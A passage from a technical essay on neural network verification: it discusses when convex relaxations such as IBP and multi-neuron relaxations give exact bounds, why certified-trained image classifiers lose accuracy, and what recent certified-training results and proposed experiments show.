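The outer ReLU's argument is at most $M - m$, so IBP bounds the result between $m$ and $M$, however loose its bounds on $q$ are. The theorem would therefore also hold with IBP in place of $\mathcal{P}_1$, so it doesn't show that joint relaxations have an advantage over single-neuron ones.

### One ReLU with all its layer's inputs

Mao and colleagues give a better comparison in a case study in the same paper. They define $\mathcal{M}_1$, a much weaker relaxation than $\mathcal{P}_1$. In each layer, it relates the output of one chosen ReLU to all the layer's inputs and uses the triangle relaxation for the other ReLUs. For the network $y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$, it gives the same inequalities as the multi-input relaxation, and the bounds are exact.

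For more than two numbers, the network takes the maximum of the first two, then compares the result with the third, and so on:

$$m_2 = \max(x_1, x_2), \qquad m_{i+1} = x_{i+1} + \mathrm{ReLU}(m_i - x_{i+1}).$$

Mao and colleagues show that $\mathcal{M}_1$ is exact for this network when all the inputs range from 0 to 1. The running maximum $m_i$ depends only on the first $i$ inputs, so it varies independently of $x_{i+1}$. Each comparison is therefore another two-number maximum on a box, with exact bounds on both numbers. The argument doesn't depend on the range from 0 to 1, so $\mathcal{M}_1$ is exact for this network on every box. The number of constraints grows only linearly with the number of inputs.

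The same idea works for every convex CPWL function of any number of variables, which goes beyond the case study. Such a function is the largest of finitely many affine functions $L_1(x), \dots, L_k(x)$. We build a network that copies the input vector $x$ forward through every layer and updates a running maximum:

$$y_1 = L_1(x), \qquad y_{i+1} = L_{i+1}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(y_i - L_{i+1}(x)\big).$$

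(On a bounded domain, adding a constant before each ReLU and subtracting it afterwards keeps the copied values positive, so the ReLUs that copy them are stable.)

Suppose that after some layer the relaxation allows exactly the convex hull of the real pairs $(x, y_i)$. Each allowed pair is then a weighted average of real pairs, and its $y$ is at least the true running maximum at its $x$, because that maximum is a convex function of $x$. The next layer replaces $y$ with the larger of $y$ and $L_{i+1}(x)$. The new value is at least the true new maximum at $x$ and, because taking a maximum is a convex operation, at most the same average of the new maxima at the real pairs. The new pair is therefore in the convex hull of the real pairs $(x, y_{i+1})$. By induction, this holds up to the output, and the network attains the smallest and largest outputs in the final hull.

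The same network works for every box, so this result contrasts with the last row of the table. The triangle relaxation fails to bound the maximum of two numbers exactly, whereas $\mathcal{M}_1$ can be exact for every convex CPWL function and, by negation, every concave one. Carrying $x$ forward lets the relaxation relate $y_i$ to the next affine function, even when both depend on the same inputs. Computing the relaxation can be slow because the hull for one ReLU with many inputs can have exponentially many inequalities.

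Functions that are neither convex nor concave are harder. If a network with one hidden layer can compute the function, $\mathcal{P}_1$ is exact for that network on every box. For other functions of several variables, the clipping theorem gives a separate network for each region, so it does not settle whether a single network works for all boxes.

A stronger relaxation can also save many splits in branch and bound. The network for the maximum of $d$ numbers has $2^{d-1}$ activation patterns. Mao and colleagues state that branch and bound with a single-neuron relaxation must go through all of them, while $\mathcal{P}_1$ needs no split. This is true if the verifier splits the ReLUs from first to last, because each split leaves two problems, each with one fewer number. It is also true under their formal definition, in which a single-neuron verifier stops only when every ReLU is stable.

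A verifier that starts with the last ReLU and stops as soon as the bounds are exact needs far fewer cases. If $x_d$ is at least as large as the running maximum before it, the output is $x_d$, and the remaining ReLUs don't affect it. Only the other case needs another split, so the search ends after $d$ cases. For 20 numbers, that is 20 cases, compared with 524,288 when splitting from first to last and one with $\mathcal{M}_1$.

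## Do these limits explain why certified networks are less accurate?

Networks with robustness proofs make far more mistakes than the best ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, Hwang and colleagues compare two different measures, a standard accuracy of over 99 per cent for ordinary networks and a certified accuracy of less than 63 per cent for networks with proofs. Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy also requires a proof that no change within a given radius alters the label. Hwang and colleagues don't state the radius, but their certified figure fits the published results for 2/255, which allows each colour value to change by at most two brightness steps out of 255. At 8/255, the other usual radius, the best certified accuracy is about 40 per cent.

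The best figure at 2/255 has since risen slightly. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports 65.08 per cent for a method called AD-CERT. The table shows the paper's comparison with earlier methods, in per cent. "IBP" means training on IBP's bounds alone, and the three methods below it combine those bounds with attacks. SortNet, which is not a ReLU network, is designed so that no output can change by more than the largest change to an input.

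| Method | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |
| CC-Dist | 81.55 | 64.60 | 55.13 | 35.52 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| SortNet | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |

Differences of less than a percentage point between the newest methods mean little. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained CC-Dist six times at 2/255 and got a mean certified accuracy of 64.43 ± 0.24 per cent. Melis and colleagues got only 59.80 per cent when they retrained it in their own set-up. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, found that careful tuning of older methods removes much of the newer ones' apparent advantage.

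### Where the accuracy is lost

AD-CERT trains its network (the student) with help from a teacher, a network with the same architecture that was trained only to resist attacks. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost by training for certification. In the table, accuracy under attack is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under every attack in a strong set.

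| Radius | Network | Standard | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 |
| 2/255 | Student | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55 | 41.99 | about 0 |
| 8/255 | Student | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |

The zeros are estimates based on the first ten images, none of which the verifier could certify with 1,000 seconds for each. De Palma tried 500 images with a similar teacher at 2/255 and could certify 1.2 per cent of them.

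At 2/255, the student misclassifies 20.8 per cent of the unaltered images, and attacks cause errors on another 10.8 per cent. On a further 3.3 per cent, the attacks find no error but the verifier cannot prove that none exists. At 8/255 this undecided share is below 1 per cent. Loose bounds at verification time therefore reduce these students' certified accuracy very little, partly because the verifier, α,β-CROWN, can split a query into cases. In the 2019 measurements on adversarially trained networks, the single-neuron barrier alone accounted for a gap of at least 27 points. Certified training has nearly closed that gap, but the networks it produces make more mistakes. If the limits of relaxations explain this lost accuracy, they must do so through training.

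### Training on a bound

Certified training changes the quantity that training minimizes. For each training image with label $c$:

1. A relaxation computes a lower bound $m_j$ on $f_c - f_j$ for every other class $j$, valid for all inputs within the radius.
2. The usual classification loss takes these bounds in place of the network's actual margins:

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne c} e^{-m_j}\Big).$$

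3. A gradient step changes the weights to reduce $\mathcal{L}$.

The loss falls as the margins grow, so $\mathcal{L}$ is at least as large as the loss on the worst input within the radius, and reducing $\mathcal{L}$ limits that worst-case loss. Training usually starts with a small radius and increases it gradually.

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, found that training with a tighter relaxation usually doesn't produce better networks, even though it gives a value of $\mathcal{L}$ closer to the true worst case. They trained the same networks with five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used in its training. The table gives the certified accuracy of a small convolutional network on MNIST at radius 0.3 and a slightly larger one on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

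| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous? | Sensitivity | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | Yes | Low | 86.8 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Low | 83.7 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | No | High | 75.4 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | Yes | High | 69.8 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | High | 70.2 | out of memory |

The tightness score measures how many images each relaxation certifies on one ordinary network, summed over a range of radii. hBox treats affine layers exactly and uses plain intervals for unstable ReLUs. CROWN-IBP (R) bounds the hidden neurons with IBP and the output with CROWN. The paradox has exceptions even in this study. On one network that classifies clothing images, CROWN-IBP (R) reached 41.1 per cent and IBP reached 40.4 per cent.

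In theory, a tighter relaxation should not give worse results if training is perfect. If one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, it certifies everything the other does on every network, so its best network is at least as good. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, yet training with it gave 83.7 per cent, compared with 86.8 for IBP. Gradient descent therefore failed to find a network at least as good as IBP's, even though one existed.

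### Jumps and sensitivity

Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the loss. One is that some relaxations make the loss jump when the weights change slightly. Consider the network $1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x + w)$, where $x$ ranges from −1 to 1 and $w$ is a parameter. Its true minimum is 1 for every $w$ up to 1, and IBP returns this value. CROWN uses the lower line that minimizes the area of the relaxation. This line has slope 0 for $w$ between −1 and 0, which gives a bound of 1, and slope 1 for $w$ between 0 and 1, which gives a bound of $w$. CROWN's bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as $w$ passes 0.

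Suppose we train to raise this bound, starting at $w = 0.05$. A small step to the left would raise it from 0.05 to 1. But the gradient doesn't reflect this jump. It is 1, so it points right, where the bound doesn't reach 1 until $w = 1$.

The other property is sensitivity, which is how complicated the bounds are as functions of the weights. If we move the first layer's weights a distance $\delta$ in a fixed direction, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear in $\delta$. CROWN and DeepZ divide by $u - l$ to compute the slope of a chord, and $u$ and $l$ also depend on $\delta$, so their bounds are ratios of polynomials. With two hidden layers and 100 neurons in every layer of the network, the formula of Jovanović and colleagues allows a degree of up to 60,000. Such a function can have many poor local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

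These two properties separate IBP from the other four relaxations but don't predict how those four rank. CROWN-IBP (R) has both unfavourable properties, yet on CIFAR-10 it beats hBox and DeepZ, which each have only one.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence for the role of jumps. Jovanović and colleagues loosened IBP by widening every interval that enters a ReLU by the same amount on each side. In a second version, the widening varied between zero and that amount and jumped as the weights changed. The second version is always tighter, so without the jumps it should do better. With a widening of 1 on MNIST, the first, continuous version reached 80.0 per cent. The version with jumps reached 81.8 per cent when the jumps were rare but only 57.0 per cent when they were very frequent, a drop that looseness can't explain.

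### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and poor local optima cause the paradox, removing them should let tight relaxations win. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this by replacing the loss at weights $\theta$ with its average over random changes to the weights:

$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta + \sigma\xi)\big], \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

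This average has no jumps. In the example above with $\sigma = \tfrac14$, the smoothed bound has a slope of about −0.98 at $w = 0.05$, so training now moves left, across the point where the jump was.

Their first method, PGPE, estimates this slope without differentiating the loss. At each step it draws 128 random changes to the weights, evaluates the loss with each change added and subtracted, and moves the weights in the directions that lowered the loss. The table shows the certified accuracy of a small convolutional network trained with different relaxations. A complete verifier checked every trained network.

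| Dataset and radius | IBP | DeepPoly | IBP, smoothed | DeepPoly, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23 | 90.04 | 87.02 | 91.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23 | 66.69 | 74.00 | 74.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69 | 36.72 | 34.09 | 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72 | 22.97 | 21.75 | 22.19 |

When both methods use smoothing, DeepPoly beats IBP in every row, as the explanation predicts. But smoothed DeepPoly beats ordinary IBP training only at the two smaller radii, and at 8/255 smoothing makes DeepPoly slightly worse. PGPE is a weak optimizer, because 128 directions cover very little of the space of weights. It lowers IBP's accuracy in every row, although IBP's loss had no jumps for smoothing to remove. The failure at 8/255 could therefore mean that tight bounds don't help at that radius, or only that PGPE was too weak to benefit from them.

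Their second method, RGS, is up to 40 times faster. It averages the ordinary gradients from two randomly changed copies of the network. On a CIFAR-10 network with 281,000 parameters at 2/255, RGS raised DeepPoly's certified accuracy from 53.16 to 54.91 per cent, while MTL-IBP reached 53.81. The lead grew with 1.25 million parameters, where DeepPoly with RGS reached 59.34 per cent and MTL-IBP 56.36.

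These results support tight relaxations more clearly than they support the explanation by jumps. Averaging gradients doesn't reveal a jump. In the example, CROWN's gradient is 0 on one side and 1 on the other, so any average is between 0 and 1 and never points left. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS need not recover the smoothed gradient when the loss is discontinuous. RGS may succeed because of some other effect of the noise. On the 281,000-parameter network, DeepPoly beat IBP by almost 8 points even without smoothing, so the paradox depends on the network and the radius.

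### Mixing bounds with attacks

The leading methods for ReLU networks keep IBP but give it less influence. MTL-IBP minimizes

$$(1 - \alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}$ is the loss on an adversarial example and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss and IBP gives an upper bound, so the mixture may be on either side of the true value. This doesn't affect the validity of the certificates, because a sound verifier checks the finished network.

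CC-Dist and AD-CERT add a teacher network. AD-CERT replaces the attack loss in the formula with a distillation loss. The student is given an attacked image and trained to match the class probabilities that the teacher gives for the unmodified image. CC-Dist trains the student so that its last hidden layer resembles the teacher's.

At 2/255, mixing raises certified accuracy by about 8 to 9 points over pure IBP training and standard accuracy by 11 to 14. At 8/255, it raises standard accuracy by 5 to 7 points but certified accuracy by at most 0.6. Melis and colleagues also varied $\alpha$, the weight on IBP, between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. As they lowered it, standard accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, because IBP did less damage to the network, then fell sharply as the network became too hard to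 verify.

If a network computes $a + b$ and $a - b$ and adds them, the output is $2a$. When each input can change by $\varepsilon$, the output can change by $2\varepsilon$, but IBP allows $4\varepsilon$ because it bounds $a + b$ and $a - b$ separately, so $b$ doesn't cancel. For two affine layers with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$, the exact half-widths are $\lvert W_2W_1\rvert\,\varepsilon$ and IBP's are $\lvert W_2\rvert\,\lvert W_1\rvert\,\varepsilon$ (each summed over the inputs). Training on IBP's bounds therefore penalizes any cancellation between positive and negative paths. Smaller weights or fewer such paths can avoid the penalty, but either change restricts what the network can compute.

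Measurements on trained networks fit this account. Melis and colleagues cite *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao et al., 2023) as showing that IBP training makes bounds propagate more tightly through a network, while methods without IBP do not. *CTBENCH* reports that certified networks have fewer active neurons and that reducing this regularization cleverly is crucial, especially at large radii.

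### Impossibility, size or an unavoidable trade-off?

Mirman and colleagues write in their introduction that their impossibility theorems explain the accuracy gap, and later, more cautiously, that they help to explain it. But the benchmarks use one fixed radius. In that setting, the three-point theorem doesn't apply, and the approximation theorems guarantee that a certifiable network exists whenever some continuous classifier is robust on the test images.

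The training results also suggest that the theorems don't set the ceiling on accuracy. AD-CERT and the IBP baseline use the same type of seven-layer convolutional network, but AD-CERT's certified accuracy at 2/255 is 9 points higher, so better networks were possible than IBP training produced. These scores also don't require an IBP proof, because the final verifier uses tighter bounds and branch and bound.

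The theorems could still help explain the lower accuracy indirectly. They prove that IBP is unavoidably inexact for many functions, and a loss built on IBP penalizes that inexactness. The impossibility result and the regularization may then reflect the same problem, but only measurements can show how much it reduces accuracy.

Baader and colleagues suggest that tighter relaxations would give training a larger set of usable networks if the optimization problems could be solved. Their results for functions of one variable support this. For functions of several variables, even the triangle relaxation can't always be exact, but a certificate only has to establish the sign of the margin, and inexact bounds are enough for that when the margin is large.

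De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at 8/255, where SortNet leads them by 4.6 points. If "fundamental" means that no ReLU network could match SortNet, the approximation theorems contradict this suspicion. SortNet is continuous and provably robust on 40.39 per cent of the test images, so some ReLU network has IBP certificates for all of those images. That network may be far too large to build, so we can infer little from its existence about the gap in practice.

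Size makes a difference at the scales researchers have tried. In the comparison by Balauca and colleagues, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 rises from 53.81 per cent with 281,000 parameters to 56.36 with 1.25 million and 63.24 with 17.2 million. (Melis and colleagues give 64.41 for the largest network.) The largest network also has more layers, so width and depth both contribute. But size alone can't explain why the teacher is more accurate than the student, because they have the same architecture. A certifiable network may need more neurons than an ordinary one to compute an equally accurate function.

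Robustness itself may also reduce accuracy, even when it isn't proven. The teacher networks in Melis and colleagues' work were never trained on a relaxation, yet their standard accuracy falls from 88.67 per cent at 2/255 to 73.55 per cent at 8/255 (78.95 per cent for a second teacher). At 2/255, the teacher withstands attacks on only 72.41 per cent of the images. A method that matched this robustness and proved it in every case would gain 7.3 points over AD-CERT but remain far below 99 per cent. Most of the gap that Hwang and colleagues describe therefore isn't specific to certification.

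The trade-off may still be avoidable. Changes of this size rarely alter what a photograph shows, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust presumably exists. Adversarial training may fail to find it because of limited data, limited networks or poor optimization. *CTBENCH* found that certified networks share many of their mistakes, which could mean that some images are hard for any robust classifier, or only that similar training methods produce similar errors.

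IBP's regularization is the best-supported of these explanations at 2/255, where reducing it brought the largest gains. At 8/255 the cause is much less clear, because neither mixing nor smoothing has helped much.

### Experiments that could separate the causes

One could test the role of optimization by starting hBox training from a network already trained with IBP. hBox certifies at least as many images on that network as IBP does, which is more than it usually certifies after hBox training. If the hBox loss on the IBP-trained network is lower than at the end of ordinary hBox training, the optimizer failed to find a lower loss that was attainable. If the loss is higher, even though hBox certifies more images, then the loss predicts certified accuracy poorly.

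Measuring certified accuracy on the *training* images would help to show whether network size or data is the limit. If it stays low as networks grow, the networks or the optimizer can't fit the task. If it approaches 100 per cent while certified accuracy on test images stays low, the problem is generalization, which theorems about the functions a network can represent don't explain.

Small networks could be trained without relaxations. PGPE needs only the value of the loss, so a complete verifier could supply the exact worst case. Any remaining accuracy gap from ordinary training would then be due to robustness, the data or the optimizer. Supporting the explanation by Mirman and colleagues would require a different kind of theorem, for example that every network below a certain size fails on a certain share of real images at a fixed radius.

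Training with multi-neuron relaxations would test whether bounds tighter than the triangle relaxation's help. Mao and colleagues write that existing work on certified training focuses on single-neuron relaxations, and they leave multi-neuron training to future work. They expect it to be more effective because of their clipping theorem, but that theorem would also hold for IBP. A better reason to try it is that convex functions can be expressed by networks that $\mathcal{M}_1$ bounds exactly.

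The idea has been partly tested. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) includes a network with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons that was trained with a penalty based on semidefinite programming, which can relate the neurons of a layer to one another. Balauca and colleagues point out that PGPE could also train with multi-neuron constraints. The tightest relaxation they tried, α-CROWN, reached 85.15 per cent on a very small MNIST network, against 85.00 for DeepPoly. Computing time is the main obstacle. PRIMA's fastest result in the earlier comparison took 13 seconds per image. At that speed, the 256 loss evaluations in one PGPE step would take almost an hour for a single training image.
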